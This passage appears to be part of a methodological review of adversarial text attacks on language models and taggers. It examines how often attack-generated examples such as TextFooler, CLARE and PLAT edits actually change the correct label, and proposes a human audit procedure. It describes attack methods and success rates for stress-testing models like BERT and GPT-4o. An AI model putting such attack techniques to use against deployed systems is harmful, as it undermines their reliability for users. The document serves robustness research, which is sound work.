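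None of these studies tagged sentences that an attack had edited, and such sentences may be harder to tag. Even an F1 of 85 would be too low for retagging every sentence. With 1.7 names per sentence and an 85% chance of tagging each one correctly, about a quarter of the sentences would have at least one error. If an edit changes the correct tags in only 5% of sentences, copying the old tags is more accurate than retagging.

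It would be better to have a language model tag both the original and the edited sentence. If it tags "Wilson" as a company before the edit and as a person afterwards, the edit has probably changed the correct tag. If it makes the same mistake on both versions, its tags still match, so the mistake doesn't falsely signal a change. People would then need to retag only the sentences where the model's tags differ, plus a sample of the others to check for changes the model missed.

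Human retagging is uncertain too. For FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues used four annotators per sentence. Agreement was weak on the three NER tests for which they report it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The whole effort cost €7,233 for about 6,800 finished examples across four tasks, or roughly €1 each.

FLUKE also reports that the labels changed in 94% to 100% of the sentences in those tests. In FLUKE, a label appears to include the text of the name, so replacing "Anna" with "Dongxin" changes the label even though both name people. The reported figure is therefore not a rate of label shift as defined here.

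Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether using GPT-4o both to write the edits and to take the test was circular. They found no significant correlation between how well it wrote a type of edit and how well it handled that edit, but people supplied their labels. If a language model also supplied the tags, and the victim came from the same family, the two would probably share many mistakes, and the attack would miss them. The parsing experiments support this, since references with the victim's own design led to the fewest errors per word.

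## How often generated examples turn out to be invalid

Most measurements of invalid examples come from sentence classification, usually deciding whether a review is positive or negative. With only two labels, an attack counts as successful when the model switches to the other label, so if the edit also changed the correct label, the model is right and the success is false. In sequence labelling, a tagger's output can differ from both the old correct tags and the new ones, so some successes with label shift are still real errors. The share of successes with label shift is therefore only an upper limit on the share that are false.

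### Ratings of meaning and stricter filters

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people original and edited reviews and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one failure, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

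They then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. A replacement word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the edited text needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original text, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. Average ratings rose from between 3.1 and 3.4 to between 3.9 and 4.2, but the attack now rarely succeeded:

| Filters | Attack success on BERT, five datasets |
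|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85–95% |
| All three strict filters | 5–15% |
| Strict filters without the word limit | 53–87% |
| Strict filters without the text limit | 23–45% |
| Strict filters without the grammar checker | 6–15% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the effect, which supports comparing individual words instead of whole sentences. The context attack in *Breaking BERT* uses the same kind of word vectors with a limit of only 0.5.

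These results don't show that about 80% of TextFooler's successes were invalid, because limits this strict also block harmless edits. In the earlier toy model, a limit of 0.98 would block replacing even one word with an unrelated one in any sentence of fewer than 50 words. The ratings don't show what share of examples were invalid either, because they are averages and because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be positive.

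### The 90% figure from Adversarial GLUE

The much-quoted figure that about 90% of adversarial examples are invalid or ambiguous comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). Wang, Xu and colleagues ran 14 kinds of attack on five language tasks to build this robustness test. Most of the rejected examples never reached a human reader.

The first, automatic filter kept only examples that fooled all three models under attack (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) and dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. This removed 60–80% of the examples. An example can be valid even if it doesn't fool all three models, so much of the 90% has nothing to do with validity.

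Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example if at least four workers agreed on a label and that label matched the original. About 30–40% of the examples failed because too few workers agreed, and another 20–30% because the majority chose a different label. The 20–30% figure is the closest to a rate of label shift.

Even that range doesn't describe attacks in general, because the automatic filter probably selects for examples whose correct label has changed. When the label has changed, all three models are likely to predict the new one, whereas a real error may occur in only one model. Suppose the correct label has changed in 20% of successful attacks. If 90% of those carry over to the other models, but only 30% of the real errors do, label changes make up 43% of the remaining examples. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect,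 and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

The agreement rule also rejects some valid examples. Workers qualified by getting at least 85% of the practice questions right. If five workers each had an independent 85% chance of labelling a valid example correctly, fewer than four would label it correctly 16% of the time.

With both filters applied, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95% to 9%, and no attack succeeded more than 11% of the time on any task. These rates underestimate real success for the same reasons that 90% overestimates invalidity.

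Typos did the least harm to validity. On film reviews, the workers' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.50 for an attack that makes typos and 0.20 for TextFooler. People can usually tell what a misspelled adjective was meant to be, but misspelling a name is riskier, as with "Pairs" for "Paris".

### Nine attacks compared with unedited text

People also mislabel unedited text, so a rate of invalid examples needs a baseline. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) provided one in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which 378 people judged over 3,000 short reviews, some unedited and some edited by one of nine word-level attacks. Each person first labelled five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. In a later part, people saw the edited and unedited versions of a text together and rated how well the edit preserved the meaning, from 1 to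 4.

| Attack | People gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| All edited texts | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would give 28% of the edited texts a different label. But people also gave 11% of the unedited texts a different label, so the edits don't account for all of the 28%.

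We can estimate the share s of edited texts whose correct label changed. If people are right 88.8% of the time whether or not the label has changed, they give the original label to 0.888(1 − s) + 0.112s of the edited texts. Setting this equal to 0.719 gives s ≈ 22%. If the edits instead make some texts so ambiguous that people guess, the 0.112 becomes 0.5, and s, now the share of ambiguous texts, rises to about 44%. Both explanations fit the same data.

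The differences between attacks matter more than the average. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all take their replacements from a language model, and all three did worse than TextFooler, which uses synonyms. For CLARE's examples, people chose the original label only slightly more often than chance. This gives some support to label shift as an explanation for Chen and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa's suggestions hurt taggers' performance more than synonyms do, although the result concerns sentiment, not names.

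The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, so limiting the number of edits would not have helped preserve it. Edits can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. The Kuleshov attack's edits scored poorly for preserving meaning, but people gave the original label almost as often as they did for unedited text.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) found much the same for CLARE in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*. They took 100 successful attacks on restaurant reviews and asked whether the changes contradicted the original sentiment. The original label still held in 49.8% of CLARE's examples and 53.5% of those from MAYA, an attack that also rewrites phrases. One of CLARE's edits replaced "plummeted" with "soared" in a description of the food's quality. The classifier then labelled the review positive,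 which was a reasonable reading.

Their own attack, PLAT, filters edits by label instead of by meaning. It adapts a language model to the reviews of each class and calculates how likely a new phrase is in a positive review and in a negative one. It keeps the phrase only if the ratio

R = (likelihood under the original label) / (highest likelihood under any other label)

is at least 1. The label survived in 77.1% of PLAT's examples, and the attack still succeeded on 98.4% of reviews. The high success rate is less surprising given that PLAT generates 5,000 candidates for each phrase and needs only one that passes the filter and fools the victim. With so many attempts, the search can also find the filter's mistakes, which may be why nearly a quarter of the examples were still invalid.

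### Language models as judges

Recent studies often use a language model to check edited texts. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for cases where the attacker can make few queries, had GPT-4o label reviews edited by five attacks. Ten volunteers labelled a smaller sample. The table gives the share of edited texts that received the original label:

| Attack | Short reviews, GPT-4o | Short reviews, people | Long reviews, GPT-4o | Long reviews, people |
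|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

On unedited text, GPT-4o matched the dataset's label for 91.5% of short reviews and 93.3% of long ones. After the edits, GPT-4o's label differed from the dataset's for about a third of the short reviews. Long reviews kept their labels more often under every attack except HLA, probably because they express the same opinion several times.

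The averages from GPT-4o and the volunteers were never more than about four points apart, even though the volunteers saw edits made with a larger query budget. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they agreed about individual texts, because two judges who each keep the original label for 66% of texts could agree on as few as 32% of them.

The edits can also fool a language model that is judging them. *LBA* aimed the attacks at GPT-4o, and the model's label changed on 72% of short reviews. Some of those changes will have been correct, but probably not all. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text therefore doesn't tell us its accuracy on adversarial text.

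Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a language model to judge meaning instead of labels. Their attacks rephrase a question to make a model stray from a text it has been given, and the judge decides whether the original and rephrased questions imply each other. Running the judge on every candidate is impractical for attacks that produce thousands, so Sharma and colleagues use a similarity score during the search and the judge only on the results.

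Sentences with the same meaning can need different tags, though, as the two descriptions of the German-born striker showed. A judge of NER examples therefore has to apply the dataset's guidelines rather than test for equivalent meaning, and the language models in *Universal NER v2* were poor at applying guidelines.

### What people rated in the NER studies

For *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson and colleagues asked four doctoral students with a background in linguistics to rate grammar on a five-point scale. Two rated news sentences and two rated medical ones, with a fifth of the sentences shared within each pair. Agreement was only fair for news (a weighted kappa of 0.353, which gives partial credit for near misses) and slight for medical text (0.177), so they reported each student's ratings separately:

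| Sentences | News, rater 1 | News, rater 2 | Medical, rater 3 | Medical, rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.51 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.78 |
| Context edited | 3.05 | 3.68 | 3.86 | 4.35 |
| Name replaced | 3.30 | 4.37 | 3.85 | 4.67 |

Every rater scored the grammar as worse after context edits, while replacing names made no statistically significant difference. The result for names is weak evidence about label shift, because a new name can fit the grammar and still need a different tag, as with "Washington administration" and "Clinton administration".

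The raters saw the original versions of some sentences and the edited versions of others, a precaution that an audit of tags would also need. If the students had also tagged the names in the sentences they rated, the study would have produced a rate of label shift.

Yang and colleagues had ten people, five with a background in computer science and five in the humanities, rank edited sentences for fluency. They ranked 60 sets, half English and half Chinese, each containing one sentence from each of three attacks, ViBA, RockNER and CLARE. The best sentence in each set scored 3 and the worst 1. ViBA averaged 2.23 in English and 2.20 in Chinese, and the other two averaged between 1.83 and 1.97. Random ranking would give each attack an average of 2, so ViBA's lead is modest. Rankings also can't show whether any sentence in a set was fluent, since one always comes first.

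Neither study asked anyone to tag the edited sentences. For NER, the closest figure to a validity rate still comes from Yu and colleagues, who checked 50 successful attacks each from BERT-Attack and CLARE and found no error in about three quarters of them. Han and colleagues ran a small annotation study for part-of-speech tagging, but the volunteers could see the reference models' answers.

The rates of invalid examples for sentiment are a poor substitute for NER rates. NER has many more tags that can change, which should raise the rate, but most NER attacks leave names unchanged, which should lower it. CLARE's record on reviews is a reason to check its NER version first, but we can't predict the result from that record.

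### An adequate audit

An audit has to establish the correct tags of the edited sentences without relying on the old ones. It could work like this:

1. Draw 200 of the attack's reported successes at random, and add the original of each.
2. Split the 400 sentences into two sessions, each with 100 edited and 100 unedited sentences. Put the two versions of a sentence in different sessions, some weeks apart.
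3. Have two annotators tag every sentence independently from the dataset's guidelines. They see no old tags and no model output, and nobody tells them which sentences an attack has edited.
4. Have a third person settle disagreements, also without this information, and record cases where the guidelines allow more than one answer.
5. Carry the annotators' tags for each original over to its edited version and compare them with the tags they gave the edited version. A difference is a label shift.
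6. Compare the victim's output with the new tags and recompute the success rate.

Having the annotators retag the original sentences keeps their disagreements with the dataset's tags from counting as label shift. Including the same 50 unedited sentences in both sessions would show how often an annotator tags the same sentence differently.

In an audit, it is worth the extra time to have annotators tag edited sentences from scratch instead of correcting the old tags. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test with sentiment and emotion labels in which two annotators took about 50% longer, and agreed slightly less, when they could not see a language model's labels, so the researchers went back to showing them. However, the slightly higher agreement may itself come from the labels' influence, and the old tags in an edited sentence are least reliable where the annotator needs to notice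 a change.

If a share p of n sampled successes is invalid, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 examples and 30% invalid, the margin is about 6 points, so the true share probably lies between 24% and 36%. A margin of 3 points would take about 900 examples. If two attacks were compared using 200 examples each, only differences of about 13 points or more would be reliably detectable.

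Many published attacks produce so few successful examples that annotators could check all of them rather than a sample. SeqAttack's version of BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of 256 sentences, or about 113 examples. If annotators found 30% of those invalid, the corrected success rate would be 31%. FLUKE's annotation cost roughly €1 per finished example. At that rate, auditing 400 sentences would cost about €400, although careful tagging by trained annotators could cost more.

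A language model could extend the audit to a larger set, provided people measure its mistakes first. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. The test should use edited sentences, since those are what the model will judge. Suppose people audit 200 of 2,000 successful attacks and find that the model detects 80% of the label shifts but also flags 10% of the other sentences. If it flags 31% of all 2,000, the estimated share with label shift is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 30%.
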